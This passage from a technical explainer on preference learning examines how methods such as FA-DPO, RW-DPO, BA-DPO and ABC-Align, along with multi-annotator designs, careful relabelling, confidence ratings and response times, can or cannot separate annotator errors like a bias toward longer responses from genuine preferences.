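| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 0% | 73.1% | 70.8% |
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 20% | 69.8% | 61.7% |
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 70.8% | 54.1% |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 40% | 98.8% | 62.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 78.9% | 66.6% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 78.5% | 64.4% |

Pythia-1B has about a billion parameters, and the other two models have seven or eight times as many. The larger models' answers also improved. With 40% of labels flipped, GPT-4o chose answers from the FA-DPO version of Llama over those from the model before preference training 68.5% of the time, compared with 56.1% for the best alternatives.

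This is good evidence that FA-DPO can recover preferences when the errors have roughly the form it assumes, even if its flip model lacks some of the relevant features. But the errors were unusually regular, since every label above the threshold was reversed and no others were. An annotator like this would always report the opposite of her preference on certain kinds of pair and never make a mistake on the rest.

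Even these labels could also mean that people really do prefer worse answers on the pairs above the threshold. That is implausible, so it is reasonable to treat the reversals as errors. But if errors favoured longer responses, the labels could also mean that people like longer answers, which is plausible. None of the runs added errors of this kind.

The run without added flips is closer to ordinary preference data, and its results were mixed. Pythia-1B's accuracy on UltraFeedback was 2.3 percentage points above the best alternative, but its win rate against the model before preference training was 66.9%, almost the same as ordinary DPO's 67.0%. The test labels came from the same source as the training labels, though without the close pairs, so higher accuracy would not show whether the original scores overrated long answers.

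A simulation in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* suggests how much FA-DPO's success depends on knowing what kind of feature causes the flips. The simulation tied flips to a feature unrelated to true preferences and measured error as the angle between the learned and true preference directions. Training on clean labels gave an error of about 9 degrees. With 20% of labels flipped, all the methods tested had errors of 22 to 24 degrees, and with 40% flipped, 58 to 59 degrees. The simulation did not include FA-DPO, and none of the methods it tested modelled flip rates as a function of features.

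### Reliability weights for individual labels

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* also introduces a method, RW-DPO, that doesn't require knowing which features cause errors. It gives each comparison a weight w, the probability that the label matches the true preference. With as many weights as labels, the method could fit almost any data. To prevent that, it penalizes every weight below 1, and so relies on most labels being right.

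A single label reveals little about its own reliability. Suppose an analyst knows the true reward gap d in a pair, and also knows that half of all labels are flips. The best possible guess about whether this particular label is a flip will be wrong with probability

1/(1 + e^|d|),

or 27% for a gap of 1 and 5% for a gap of 3. The paper proves that finding every flip in a dataset of n comparisons takes gaps of about log n. For 20,000 comparisons that is 9.9, at which point 99.995% of people would agree on the better response. And if a label is only partly reliable, one observation cannot determine its weight at all.

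The paper also describes a pattern of errors that can cause RW-DPO to learn the wrong preference even when most labels are right. To apply this to length, suppose people care only about quality, but annotators choose the wrong response in exactly those pairs where a bonus for length would change the winner. Every label then agrees with a preference for quality plus length. Ordinary DPO learns this mixture, and RW-DPO, which starts from the DPO solution, stays close to it because no label contradicts it.

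Other methods judge each label by how well it agrees with the model being trained. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates the probability that each label is correct from the model's current preferences and a reliability score for the annotator. This can go wrong if the model has already learned the annotators' bias. For the equally good pair in World B, annotators choose the longer response 69% of the time. If the model has learned that figure and the annotator's reliability is 0.8, the method would rate a label for the longer response 90% likely to be correct and a label for the shorter one 64% likely. But every label for the shorter response is correct, while 28% of the labels for the longer one are errors.

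Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, also use the model's own preferences as evidence. Their method treats each label as partly correct, partly flipped and partly tied, in shares that depend on how strongly the model agrees with it. They note that these shares are not calibrated probabilities. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, the resulting models won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method.

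These gains don't necessarily come from finding errors. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* tested PLC-DPO and RW-DPO on data with 10%, 20% and 30% of labels randomly flipped, and measured how much of each method's total correction fell on the flipped labels. PLC-DPO's shares were 10%, 20% and 30%, no better than chance, while RW-DPO's were 26%, 43% and 51%. Yet both methods produced models that beat DPO trained on clean labels about 54% of the time, and both also beat it when no labels had been flipped.

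## What do several annotators per comparison add?

When several people judge the same comparison, developers can see how often those people agree and how often they choose the longer response. Under some conditions, developers can determine the flip rates from this agreement. Liu and colleagues prove in their Theorem 5 that three noisy labels per example are enough to identify the transition matrix without anchor points, and that one or two are not.

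The three labels must have the same flip rates and be independent given the example and its true label. They must also be informative, which for a choice between two responses means that the flip rates e₊ and e₋ must not sum to exactly 1. Even then, the theorem does not determine which true label is which.

### What agreement reveals

If the true label favours the longer response, each annotator records it with probability 1 − e₊. If the true label favours the shorter one, each records the longer with probability e₋. Write q₁ for the probability that one annotator records the longer response (the q used so far), q₂ for the probability that two annotators both do, and q₃ for the probability that all three do. Because the annotators err independently, we can multiply their probabilities:

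q₁ = p(1 − e₊) + (1 − p)e₋

q₂ = p(1 − e₊)² + (1 − p)e₋²

q₃ = p(1 − e₊)³ + (1 − p)e₋³

A single label supplies only the first equation. Three labels supply all three, which is as many as there are unknowns. Some algebra shows that 1 − e₊ and e₋ are the two solutions z of

z² − sz + t = 0, where s = (q₃ − q₁q₂)/(q₂ − q₁²) and t = sq₁ − q₂.

Suppose q₁ = 0.62, q₂ = 0.46 and q₃ = 0.3608. Then s = 1 and t = 0.16, and the solutions are 0.8 and 0.2. Annotators therefore err 20% of the time in each direction, and p is 0.7.

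Two labels per comparison give only two equations for the three unknowns p, e₊ and e₋. Liu and colleagues demonstrate this with a second account that has p = 0.8, e₊ = 0.242 and e₋ = 0.07, and the same q₁ and q₂ up to rounding. Both accounts predict that two annotators will both choose the longer response 46% of the time, both choose the shorter 22% of the time, and otherwise disagree, but the accounts make different predictions for three annotators.

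| Annotators who record the longer response | p = 0.7, e₊ = e₋ = 0.2 | p = 0.8, e₊ = 0.242, e₋ = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 36.1% | 34.8% |
| Two | 29.8% | 33.7% |
| One | 18.2% | 14.3% |
| None | 15.9% | 17.2% |

The two columns differ by at most four percentage points, so telling them apart would take at least a few hundred comparisons with three labels each.

### Kruskal's theorem

The proof that three labels are enough relies on a theorem that Joseph Kruskal published in the 1970s. It concerns a hidden variable with K possible values, each with a positive probability, and n observed variables that are independent once we know the hidden value. For each observed variable, draw up a table with one row per hidden value, listing the probabilities of what we would observe. The Kruskal rank of a table is the largest number such that any set of that many rows is linearly independent.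 If the ranks add up to at least

2K + n − 1,

the data determine every table, except that the hidden values could swap names.

Here the hidden variable is the true label, so K = 2, and each annotator's table is a transition matrix. The matrix has rank 2 if the label is informative, because its two rows differ, and rank 1 if the label is uninformative, meaning the annotator's choice has the same probabilities whichever response is better. Three informative labels have a total rank of 6, the minimum the theorem requires. Two have a total of 4, but would need 5. Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not always necessary, so Liu and colleagues needed a separate example to show that two labels fail.

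Kruskal's theorem also allows the three tables to differ, so annotators may have different flip rates, provided the data record who gave each label. The calculation is the one described earlier for independent features, with two more annotators in place of the two features.

Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, derive the same number differently. They treat the labels of one example as draws from a mixture of multinomial distributions, one for each true label. They then apply an older result that such a mixture is identifiable only with at least 2C − 1 draws, where C is the number of possible labels. Two possible labels therefore require at least three draws, and adding "tie" as a third label raises the minimum to five.

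They object that Liu and colleagues' condition is hard to translate into a property of an annotator. But the translation is easy for two responses, where annotators must record the longer one as preferred at different rates depending on whether it is truly better.

### Do the annotators share one true label?

The theorem assumes that all three annotators are trying to report the same true label, and that this label is uncertain. The uncertainty matters because the denominator of s is

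q₂ − q₁² = p(1 − p)(1 − e₊ − e₋)²,

which is zero when p is 0 or 1.

Suppose the developer's guideline settles which response is better in each pair. When the shorter response is better, each annotator records the longer one as better with probability e₋. With a thousand annotators, the developer would estimate that probability very precisely but still wouldn't know whether it was an error rate or a rate of correct answers.

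The developer could instead pool many pairs with the same flip rates. Then p is the share of those pairs in which the longer response is better, and the theorem applies to the whole group. But pooling requires the noise within the group to be class-dependent, and in World B the flip rate varies with quality even among pairs with the same length gap.

If the standard is each annotator's own preference, there is no shared true label. In the Bradley–Terry model, each annotator draws a choice separately and may then misreport it. The recorded labels for a comparison are independent draws with probability q. Their agreement depends only on q, so extra annotators only make the estimate of q more precise. For example, if two responses are equally good and q = 0.69 for the longer one, then in both World A and World B three annotators will all choose the longer response 33% of the time and all choose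 the shorter 3% of the time.

The three-label calculation can give misleading results on such data. Suppose no annotator errs, and the share of people who truly prefer the longer response is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a group of comparisons. Three annotators are then equally likely to cast zero, one, two or three votes for the longer response. From those frequencies, the formula gives p = 0.5 and flip rates of 21% in each direction. All of this apparent error is real disagreement, which the theorem excludes by assuming a shared true label.

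The solution with 21% flip rates wrongly assumes that the comparisons fall into two uniform kinds, and adding a fourth annotator could reveal the mistake. Under that solution, four annotators would split two against two in 16.7% of comparisons, but they would actually do so in 20%. The mismatch would not show how much of the disagreement is error.

The theorem therefore suits standards that are independent of the annotators, such as factual accuracy or an expert's verdict. It can't separate error from preference when the aim is to learn what the annotators themselves prefer.

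### Errors with a common cause

Annotators who share the same length bias can still err independently, as long as the bias misleads each of them separately and with the same probability on every pair in the group. Independence fails when something unrecorded makes them all more likely to err on the same pairs.

Suppose the shorter response is truly better in half of a group of comparisons. Annotators judged half of the comparisons under an early version of the instructions, which told them to reward thoroughness, and nobody recorded which half. Under those instructions, each annotator chooses the longer response 60% of the time when the shorter one is better. Annotators make no other errors, so e₋ averages 0.30 and e₊ is 0.

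| | True value | Three-label estimate |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| e₊ | 0 | 0.06 |
| e₋ (average) | 0.30 | 0.08 |

The early instructions often led all three annotators to make the same mistake. Because they agreed, the formula treats most of these mistakes as true preferences for the longer response. In World B, the quality gap can have a similar effect, since it changes everyone's flip rate and developers can't observe it.

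Developers might get the extra labels from language models. Liu and colleagues warn that as people add more of these labels, some are likely to become dependent on one another, because the models had similar training.

Nguyen and colleagues generate extra labels from the labels of similar examples. On a set of photographs in a hundred categories, their method raised the share of correct training labels from 56% to 68%. But the generated labels can't contain information that the original ones lacked. If annotators wrongly chose the longer response throughout a group of similar comparisons, the generated labels would contain the same error.

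### Which solution is the right way round?

In the example with solutions 0.8 and 0.2, a developer still has to decide which one is 1 − e₊. Choosing the larger assumes that e₊ + e₋ is less than 1, which means annotators record the longer response as better more often when it truly is better than when it is worse. Nguyen and colleagues make the stronger assumption that annotators are at least as likely to label a comparison correctly as incorrectly, whichever response is better, so neither flip rate can exceed one half.

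A strong habit of choosing the longer response can break this rule. If e₊ = 0.05 and e₋ = 0.6, the solutions are 0.95 and 0.6. Most annotators then choose the longer response whether or not it is better, so neither way of naming the labels satisfies the rule. The correct naming can still be identified under the weaker assumption.

A majority vote, the usual way to combine several labels, would do badly here. When the shorter response is better, the majority would be wrong 65% of the time with three annotators and 68% with five.

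Even the weaker assumption can fail. Suppose the standard is accuracy, and long answers that contain mistakes look especially thorough. Annotators might choose the longer response 75% of the time when it is worse and 70% of the time when it is better. A developer who took the larger solution as 1 − e₊ would reverse the true labels.

### Knowing who voted

Many datasets record which annotator gave each label. Ferrara and colleagues use these identities to estimate θ_k, annotator k's bias towards an attribute such as length. If only one response in a pair has the attribute, annotator k chooses it with log-odds d + θ_k, where d is its true reward minus the other response's. Each annotator's choice is a separate random draw, so the three-label theorem doesn't apply.

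In their Theorem 3, two annotators are linked if they have both judged at least one comparison in which exactly one response has the attribute. If these links connect all the annotators, directly or through others, the votes determine the difference between any two annotators' biases. As explained earlier, the votes don't determine the average bias.

In symbols, if a reward r and biases θ_k fit the votes as well as possible, the other best fits are exactly

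r + cδ + h and θ_k − c,

where c is any number, δ is 1 for a response with the attribute and 0 otherwise, and h adds the same amount to both responses in each compared pair.

Suppose Ana and Ben judge one pair of responses, Ben and Chloe judge another, and each pair has a long response and a short one. Suppose also that we know exactly how likely each annotator is to choose the longer response. In the first pair, the probability is 83% for Ana and 65% for Ben, or log-odds of 1.6 and 0.6. The quality gap is the same for both, so Ana's bias toward length must exceed Ben's by 1.0. In the second pair, the probability is 48% for Ben and 38% for Chloe, or log-odds of −0.1 and −0.5, so Ben's bias exceeds Chloe's by 0.4. Ana's bias therefore exceeds Chloe's by 1.4, although the two never judged the same pair.

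| | Shared tilt is error | Shared tilt is preference |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's bias | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Ben's bias | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Chloe's bias | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Average bias | 0.8 | 0 |
| Reward gap, first pair | 0 | 0.8 |
| Reward gap, second pair | −0.7 | 0.1 |

Both columns give the same four probabilities and the same predictions for votes not yet cast. In either column, for example, Ana would choose the longer response in the second pair with log-odds of 0.9. But the columns differ in which response in that pair is better, and in whether Ben is biased towards long answers or slightly against them. Recruiting a thousand more annotators would show how their biases differ from one another, but the average bias would remain just as uncertain.

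The links matter because each unconnected group of annotators has its own unknown average. If Ben had not judged the second pair, we couldn't compare Chloe with the others. Pairs of similar-length responses don't link annotators, because length bias doesn't affect those votes.

Even the differences between annotators may not be bias. Under the model, everyone has the same true reward, so all variation in how much people favour length counts as bias. But the votes would look the same if Ana liked more detail than Chloe does, and the 1.4 between them would then be a difference in taste.

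### Sixty simulated annotators

Ferrara and colleagues tested their method, BA-DPO, on the simulated annotators described earlier, who were biased towards certain names in signatures. They gave each of the 60 annotators two biases, one about woman-coded names and one about black-coded names, and divided the annotators into three classes of 20. Two classes favoured black-coded names, and the third leaned slightly against them.

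The dataset contained 7,177 pairs of answers with four votes each, so each annotator cast about 430 of the votes used for training. Some pairs contained the same answer twice under different names. The researchers drew each vote independently from its annotator's biased Bradley–Terry model, the same model that BA-DPO assumes. The test therefore shows what BA-DPO can recover when its assumptions hold.

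The estimated biases correlated with the planted ones at 0.95 for gender-coded names and 0.98 for race-coded names. They also predicted votes as accurately as the planted biases did. In unseen comparisons between differently race-coded names, both predicted 75.2% of votes correctly, while a single bias shared by all annotators predicted 64.9%.

A correlation, however, can't reveal whether the average is right. Adding 5 to all 60 estimates would leave it unchanged, and so would doubling them. The class averages for race-coded names show what the figure of 0.98 hides:

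| Class | Planted bias | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.62 | 1.90 |
| B | −0.34 | −0.22 |
| C | 1.11 | 0.83 |
| Average | 1.13 | 0.84 |

The estimates put the classes in the right order but too close together. The gap between A and B is 2.12 instead of 2.96. More votes or longer training could in principle correct this, because the votes determine the differences between classes. Neither would necessarily correct the average, which the votes do not determine.

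The estimated average came fairly close to the planted one because of how training was set up. The biases started at zero and the language model started at the reference model, but the biases had a much higher learning rate (0.01, against 0.0000005 for the language model), so they fit most of the shared tilt before the language model could. This was correct here because the researchers had decided that names had no value. If they had simulated people who truly valued those names by the same average amount, the votes would have had the same probabilities and the method would have produced the same estimates.

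### Why identities barely changed the language model

Ferrara and colleagues trained one version of BA-DPO with a bias pooled across all annotators, and another with an average bias plus a deviation for each annotator. The two versions produced nearly the same language model. The table gives the probability that a small model would sign with each kind of name.

| Training method | Woman-coded name | Black-coded name |
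|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.498 | 0.517 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.964 | 0.991 |
| BA-DPO, one pooled bias | 0.549 | 0.608 |
| BA-DPO, average plus deviations | 0.542 | 0.595 |
| BA-DPO, separate biases with shuffled identities | 0.849 | 0.925 |
| Group-DRO | 0.927 | 0.941 |

Their Proposition 5 explains why. A language model has no information about who will judge its response, so its implicit reward for a signature must be the same for every annotator. The annotators' deviations from the shared bias add up to zero, so a deviation that is the same for all of them must be zero. Only the shared part of the bias can therefore enter the language model, and both versions remove most of it.

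The pooled version does slightly worse partly because pooling annotators who disagree understates their average bias. Annotators with biases of 2.62, −0.34 and 1.11 would choose a black-coded name over an otherwise identical alternative 93%, 42% and 75% of the time. The average is 70%, which corresponds to a single bias of 0.85, below the three biases' average of 1.13.

The row with shuffled identities shows how much the result depends on training choices. In that run, the researchers assigned each vote to a random annotator and gave every annotator a separate bias, with no shared average. Neither this run nor the pooled one had any information about who voted, yet the probability of a woman-coded name was 0.849 in the shuffled run and 0.549 in the pooled run. Ferrara and colleagues prove that under plain gradient descent, the average of 60 separate biases moves 60 times more slowly than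 a single shared parameter. Their optimiser narrows this gap, but the biases still changed too slowly, and the language model absorbed most of the tilt.

The language model's own learning rate had a similar effect. When the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, quadrupling the learning rate raised the probability of a woman-coded name under pooled BA-DPO from 0.529 to 0.637. The estimated bias hardly changed, moving from 0.68 to 0.67.

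Group-DRO, in the last row of the table, handles disagreement by giving more weight to whichever group of annotators the model currently fits worst. It left the preference for woman-coded names almost intact, because all three classes had that bias about equally strongly and reweighting them could not cancel it.

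## What extra data can tell error from preference?

Labels from people who don't share the annotators' bias can reveal it, even when every annotator has the same bias and knowing who gave each label doesn't help. Suppose careful judges compare pairs with the same length gap in which the responses are otherwise equally good. In World A, where people really value length, the judges will choose the longer response 69% of the time, just as ordinary annotators do. In World B, where annotators choose it by mistake, the judges will choose it 50% of the time.

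### A small set of careful labels

A hundred careful labels are enough to tell these two worlds apart. The standard error is about 5 percentage points, and the predictions differ by 19 points, or 3.8 standard errors. A developer who chooses World A whenever at least 60 of the 100 labels favour the longer response will be wrong at most about 3% of the time in either world.

Measuring a mixture of World A and World B takes more labels. If 60 of 100 labels favour the longer response, the estimated length bonus is 0.41, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to about 0.8, which includes both worlds and every mixture between them. Estimating the bonus to within 0.1 takes roughly 1,500 labels.

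Developers can draw pairs at random from those with a given length gap and compare the careful judges' choices with the ordinary annotators', without knowing in advance which pairs are equally good. If quality gaps of −1, 0 and 1 are equally common, ordinary annotators choose the longer response 67% of the time. Careful judges would also choose it 67% of the time in World A, but only 50% of the time in World B.

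When the careful judges are different people from the annotators, their labels can be used to estimate p(x) but not both flip rates. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.69, the formula for q requires only that e₋ − e₊ = 0.38, so e₋ and e₊ could be 0.38 and 0, or 0.48 and 0.10. This ambiguity doesn't matter for training a reward model, which needs only p(x).

A hundred labels from a handful of judges carry less information than a hundred from different people, because each judge has habits. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use a standard formula for such clusters, in which m labels per cluster with correlation ρ increase the variance by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For five judges with 20 labels each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9. The standard error rises from 5 points to 8.5, which leaves the two worlds only 2.2 standard errors apart.

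Covering many features takes even more work. Ten ranges of length gap and five kinds of prompt make 50 combinations. At 100 careful labels per combination and ten minutes per label, that is 5,000 labels and more than 800 hours of work. Headings, confident wording and agreement with the user could each have a tilt too. A regression can estimate several tilts from the same labels, but only with an assumption about how they combine.

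The careful judges must also be free of the error. If the standard is an expert's verdict, the expert's labels are correct by definition. If the standard is what people would prefer on reflection, careful judges might still have part of the tilt. Suppose World B is real but the judges still have half of the 0.8 tilt toward length. They will choose the longer response 60% of the time, and developers will conclude that people value length at 0.4. More labels from these judges would make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

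### Correcting a large dataset with a small one

A few hundred careful labels are too few to train a good reward model, but they can correct an estimate made from a large set of ordinary labels. Suppose ordinary annotators chose the longer response in 69% of 20,000 pairs. Careful judges relabel 100 of these pairs, drawn at random, and choose the longer response in 55. The ordinary annotators had chosen it in 72 of the same 100. Their rate is therefore 17 points too high in the sample, and subtracting 17 from 69 gives an estimate of 52% for the whole dataset. Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference.

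*ABC-Align* applies a version of this correction to training, where the quantity to correct is the gradient, the direction in which the examples push the model's parameters. The cheap labels come from a "teacher", usually another model, which labels every pair. People supply trusted labels for n of the pairs. Each training step combines three average gradients:

ĝ = a · (trusted labels, small set) + b · (teacher labels, large set) + (1 − a − b) · (teacher labels, small set).

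With a = b = 1, this is the correction in the example. Let B be the difference between the gradient that the teacher's labels would give and the correct gradient. In general, the remaining bias is (1 − a)B, and b affects only the random error.

Earlier methods kept a at 1 to remove all the bias. Their random error then has a variance of at least S/n, where S is the part of the trusted gradient's variance that the teacher's labels can't predict. Adding teacher labels doesn't lower that floor. ABC-Align accepts some bias in exchange for less random error. With a very large teacher-labelled set, the best choice is

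a = B² / (B² + S/n).

In the length example, B is 0.19 and S is about 0.25 if the ordinary labels on these pairs don't help predict the careful ones. With 100 careful labels, a is 0.93 and the estimate centres on 51% instead of the correct 50%. With ten, a is 0.59 and the estimate centres on 58%, because the method leaves in much of the length error by design.

This could matter more in a real model, because a single value of a applies to all the parameters. An error about length may affect only a few directions in parameter space, while S adds up the sampling noise from every direction. If S/n were nine times B², a would be 0.1 and 90% of the length error would remain in the gradient. The method minimises total error and does not target length error specifically. In a proposed variant, the remaining bias shrinks to zero as training continues.

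Since nobody knows B or S in advance, ABC-Align adjusts a and b during training. It splits the trusted examples into two halves and multiplies gradients from one half by teacher–human differences from the other. The sampling noise in the two halves is independent, so it cancels on average. This assumes that the trusted labels are right and that both sets are random samples of the same kind of pair. Sending only difficult or controversial pairs to the careful judges would break the second assumption.

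In the main reward-model experiment, the researchers trained the scoring layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on a dataset of about 80,000 comparisons. They kept the original labels for 1% of the training pairs and flipped 20% of the rest at random. ABC-Align matched 77% of held-out labels, compared with 70% for the best unbiased method and 64% for training on the trusted labels alone. The flips were symmetric, so the experiment doesn't test a bias towards longer responses. The teacher's labels were also unusually informative because they were made from the actual label of every pair. They usually matched that label even on close calls, which a separate annotator would have to judge without seeing it.

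A second experiment used real models as teachers, with trusted labels for 5% of the pairs. According to the researchers, the first teacher disagreed with people mostly about style, such as verbosity and formatting.

| Teacher | Teacher's agreement with people | Trusted labels only | All labels pooled | Best unbiased method | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
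| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

The first row is encouraging, but the last is hard to explain. There the teacher agrees with people only half the time, so its labels carry no information, and by the paper's theory the method should do no better than an unbiased method. It still gained five points, so some of the gain in the other rows may come from steadier training rather than from information in the teacher's labels. The paper also reports only about 68% in a separate test with 5% trusted labels and 10% flips, which should have been easier than the test in which the method reached 77%.

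For length, the main limitation is the choice of trusted labels. The dataset's own human preferences served as both the trusted labels and the test. If the annotators chose longer responses by mistake, ABC-Align would have learned that mistake and scored well for repeating it.

### Changing the length and nothing else

An experiment can measure how much length affects the labels without careful judges. The experimenter writes a short and a long version of each answer with the same content, and ordinary annotators choose between them. Because the content is the same, the quality gap is 0, and the log-odds of choosing the longer version are c, the whole tilt towards length. Their choices don't show how much of c is t, the value people truly place on the extra length, and how much is annotator error.

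Knowing c is still useful. In ordinary data, longer answers may win because they tend to contain better advice. In the MultiPref dataset, much longer responses won 73% of the judgements, or 0.99 in log-odds. If longer responses won 55%, or 0.20, in a same-content experiment with similar length differences, most of the 0.99 would come from things that tend to accompany length. Only the remaining 0.20 would have to be divided between preference and error.

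If padding adds nothing of value by construction, then a preference for it is a mistake, so t = 0, all of c is error, and the experiment measures that error. But the experimenter assumed t = 0 when deciding what readers ought to value. The votes are not evidence for that assumption, because people who like padding would have cast the same votes.

That decision is easier to defend for meaningless filler than for other text that adds no facts. Someone who sleeps badly might find it useful to read the main advice again at the end of a long answer, or might think a few reassuring sentences are worth the extra length.

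Even where t is clearly 0, the result may not apply to ordinary long answers. Annotators who dislike obvious filler might still mistake headings and extra detail for thoroughness, much as GPT-4o-mini was biased toward authoritative-sounding clauses in the test by Xu, Zeng and colleagues. A test with filler alone would have missed that bias. Making the longer versions more realistic would require adding the kinds of detail that real long answers contain, but someone would then have to judge whether that detail is worth having, which is the original question.

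### Changing how people judge

Experimenters can also keep the same responses and change the conditions in which people compare them. Several such designs would give the following results for the equally good pairs, where annotators normally choose the longer response 69% of the time.

| Change | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| More time to read | Stays at 69% | Falls towards 50% if haste causes the error |
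| Same question again later | 57% give the same answer | 57% give the same answer |
| Instruction to ignore length | Falls towards 50% | Falls only if annotators can correct themselves |
| Expert judges | 69% if experts share the public's taste | 50% if experts also avoid the error |

Extra time is the most promising of these. If experimenters randomly assign annotators to a normal or a generous time limit, about 100 labels in each group give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 69% to 50%. A fall suggests error if extra time improves annotators' reading without changing what they want. An unchanged rate is harder to interpret, because some errors, such as believing that a longer answer must have taken more effort, persist despite careful reading. What counts as an error also depends on how users will read the answers. If they will skim, a hurried choice may predict their satisfaction better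 than a slow one.

Having the same people judge under both conditions helps because it rules out differences in taste between groups. The experimenter should then look at the direction of the changes rather than their number, since answers can change even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose each answer is a fresh draw. In World A, where there is no error, 21% of answers switch from the longer response to the shorter and 21% switch the other way. In World B, if the second judgement is free of error, 34.5% switch to the shorter response and 15.5% to the longer. In total, 42% of answers change in World A and 50% in World B, but only World B has a net shift toward the shorter response.

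Repeating the question under the same conditions can't distinguish the two worlds, because people agree with themselves 57% of the time in both. Either a stable habit of choosing longer responses or a stable preference for them would raise that figure.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating and rewording questions to check whether annotators have real preferences. They acknowledge that neither method would detect someone who consistently reads "helpful" as "informative" when the developer meant something else. An annotator who reads it as "thorough" would pass both checks while consistently favouring long answers.

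There is solid evidence that annotators are inconsistent. PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100, contains prompts that ask for the same thing in different words. An annotator's ratings of two equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and an equivalent request at 0.

They also found that the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest, and that removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. These results don't show that the consistent annotators were right. Part of the pattern could arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The wording comparison also used only seven pairs of prompts, and the annotators rated prompts one at a time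 instead of choosing between responses. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering annotators this way improves reward models.

Rewording a question can also mislead, as the third row of the table shows. Annotators who value length will set that preference aside if the instructions tell them to. A fall from 69% to 50% would then look like a corrected error, even though the instructions had only changed the standard annotators applied.

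Using expert judges can change the standard too. A sleep physician may not need the explanation that a patient needs in a long answer, so the difference between their choices measures the patient's error only if the physician's verdict is the standard.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest comparing raters in neutral and stressful conditions. They suspect that raters under prolonged strain come to prefer responses that give immediate, unconditional emotional validation. If a fraction f of the labels comes from strained raters, whose preference probability shifts by δ, the average preference probability shifts by fδ, regardless of the number of raters. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, the shift is 3 percentage points.

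That conclusion follows from the algebra, but the values are illustrative and the paper contains no rater data. Its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and the authors say that direct evidence about people who rank responses is limited. They plan a pilot study of the emotional style of language models, but they acknowledge that it couldn't show that raters' stress caused that style.

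The proposed comparison of rested and strained annotators would be useful for studying length if strain makes people skim. World B's 69% could be the average of 50% from rested annotators and 88% from an equal number of strained ones. A controlled study would reveal that difference, but it would miss any bias that annotators have in both states.

### Confidence ratings

Annotators could also report how sure they are of each choice. Berthon, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible*, define a confidence score as the probability that the recorded label is correct. Let r₊ be this probability for a label that favours the longer response and r₋ for one that favours the shorter. Then

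p = q r₊ + (1 − q)(1 − r₋).

The first term is the share of labels that correctly favour the longer response, and the second is the share that wrongly favour the shorter. In World A both scores are 1, which gives p = 0.69. In World B, r₋ is also 1, but only 72.5% of the labels for the longer response are correct, which gives p = 0.5. Accurate scores would therefore be enough to tell error from preference, and the flip rates could be calculated from them.

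Each label comes with only one of the two scores, so Berthon and colleagues estimate the rest during training. They train one classifier on the noisy labels and another that corrects for the current estimate of the flip rates, then update that estimate using the ratio of the two classifiers' predictions. They also need anchor points to learn which wrong label an error tends to produce, but comparisons between two responses don't require them because there is only one wrong label.

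However, an annotator's stated confidence measures how sure she feels, and an annotator misled by length may feel very sure. If World B's annotators report 95% confidence in every choice, the formula gives p = 0.67, and the developer will mistake World B for something close to World A. The scores have to be calibrated for long–short pairs in particular. Among choices of the longer response that annotators call 70% certain, 70% must be correct, and the developer needs true labels to check this.

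Berthon and colleagues tested inaccurate scores on an artificial dataset of concentric circles. They added random errors that averaged zero, then clipped the scores to between 0 and 1, and their method still performed well. Overconfidence that everyone shares doesn't average out.

They also tested on real labelling errors in a million shopping photographs, using confidence scores from a classifier they had trained and calibrated on clean labels. Accuracy was 73.35%, against 70.11% for the best alternative. This shows that a classifier can extend information from a clean subset to a much larger dataset, though the clean subset is still the source of that information.

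### Response times

People usually choose faster when their preference is strong. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) proves that response times can therefore reveal which option people prefer, even when the distribution of noise in their choices is unknown. For example, response times reveal a preference for the longer of two responses if, at every moment after the question appears, at least as many people have already chosen the longer response as the shorter one.

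To see why this works, let v be how strongly a person leans towards the longer response when choosing, with negative values for leaning towards the shorter. The sign of v determines the choice, and a larger magnitude means a faster choice. If the longer response is ahead at every moment, then leanings of at least any given strength are at least as common towards the longer response as towards the shorter. The average of v must then favour the longer response.

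The proof treats the average of v as the true preference, so it assumes that noise averages out to zero. A shared mistake about length doesn't average out, because it adds the same amount to everyone's v. Response times then reveal the direction of preference and error combined.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a more specific theory, the drift-diffusion model. Evidence builds up with random fluctuations until the total reaches ½ in favour of one response, which the annotator then chooses. The average rate of build-up, called the drift, equals the difference in reward. This model gives the same choice probabilities as Bradley–Terry. It also gives a simple formula for the reward gap, which is the average choice divided by the average response time, where choosing the longer response counts as ½ and choosing the shorter counts as −½. The paper proves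 that labels alone don't always allow a model to adapt to a new person's rewards from a few examples, and that adding response times solves this.

However, if annotators overrate length as they read, the drift is d + c, exactly as if they valued length. Response times can still help with other kinds of error. The next table applies the drift-diffusion model to equally good pairs, in units where the average decision takes 0.25 without any tilt.

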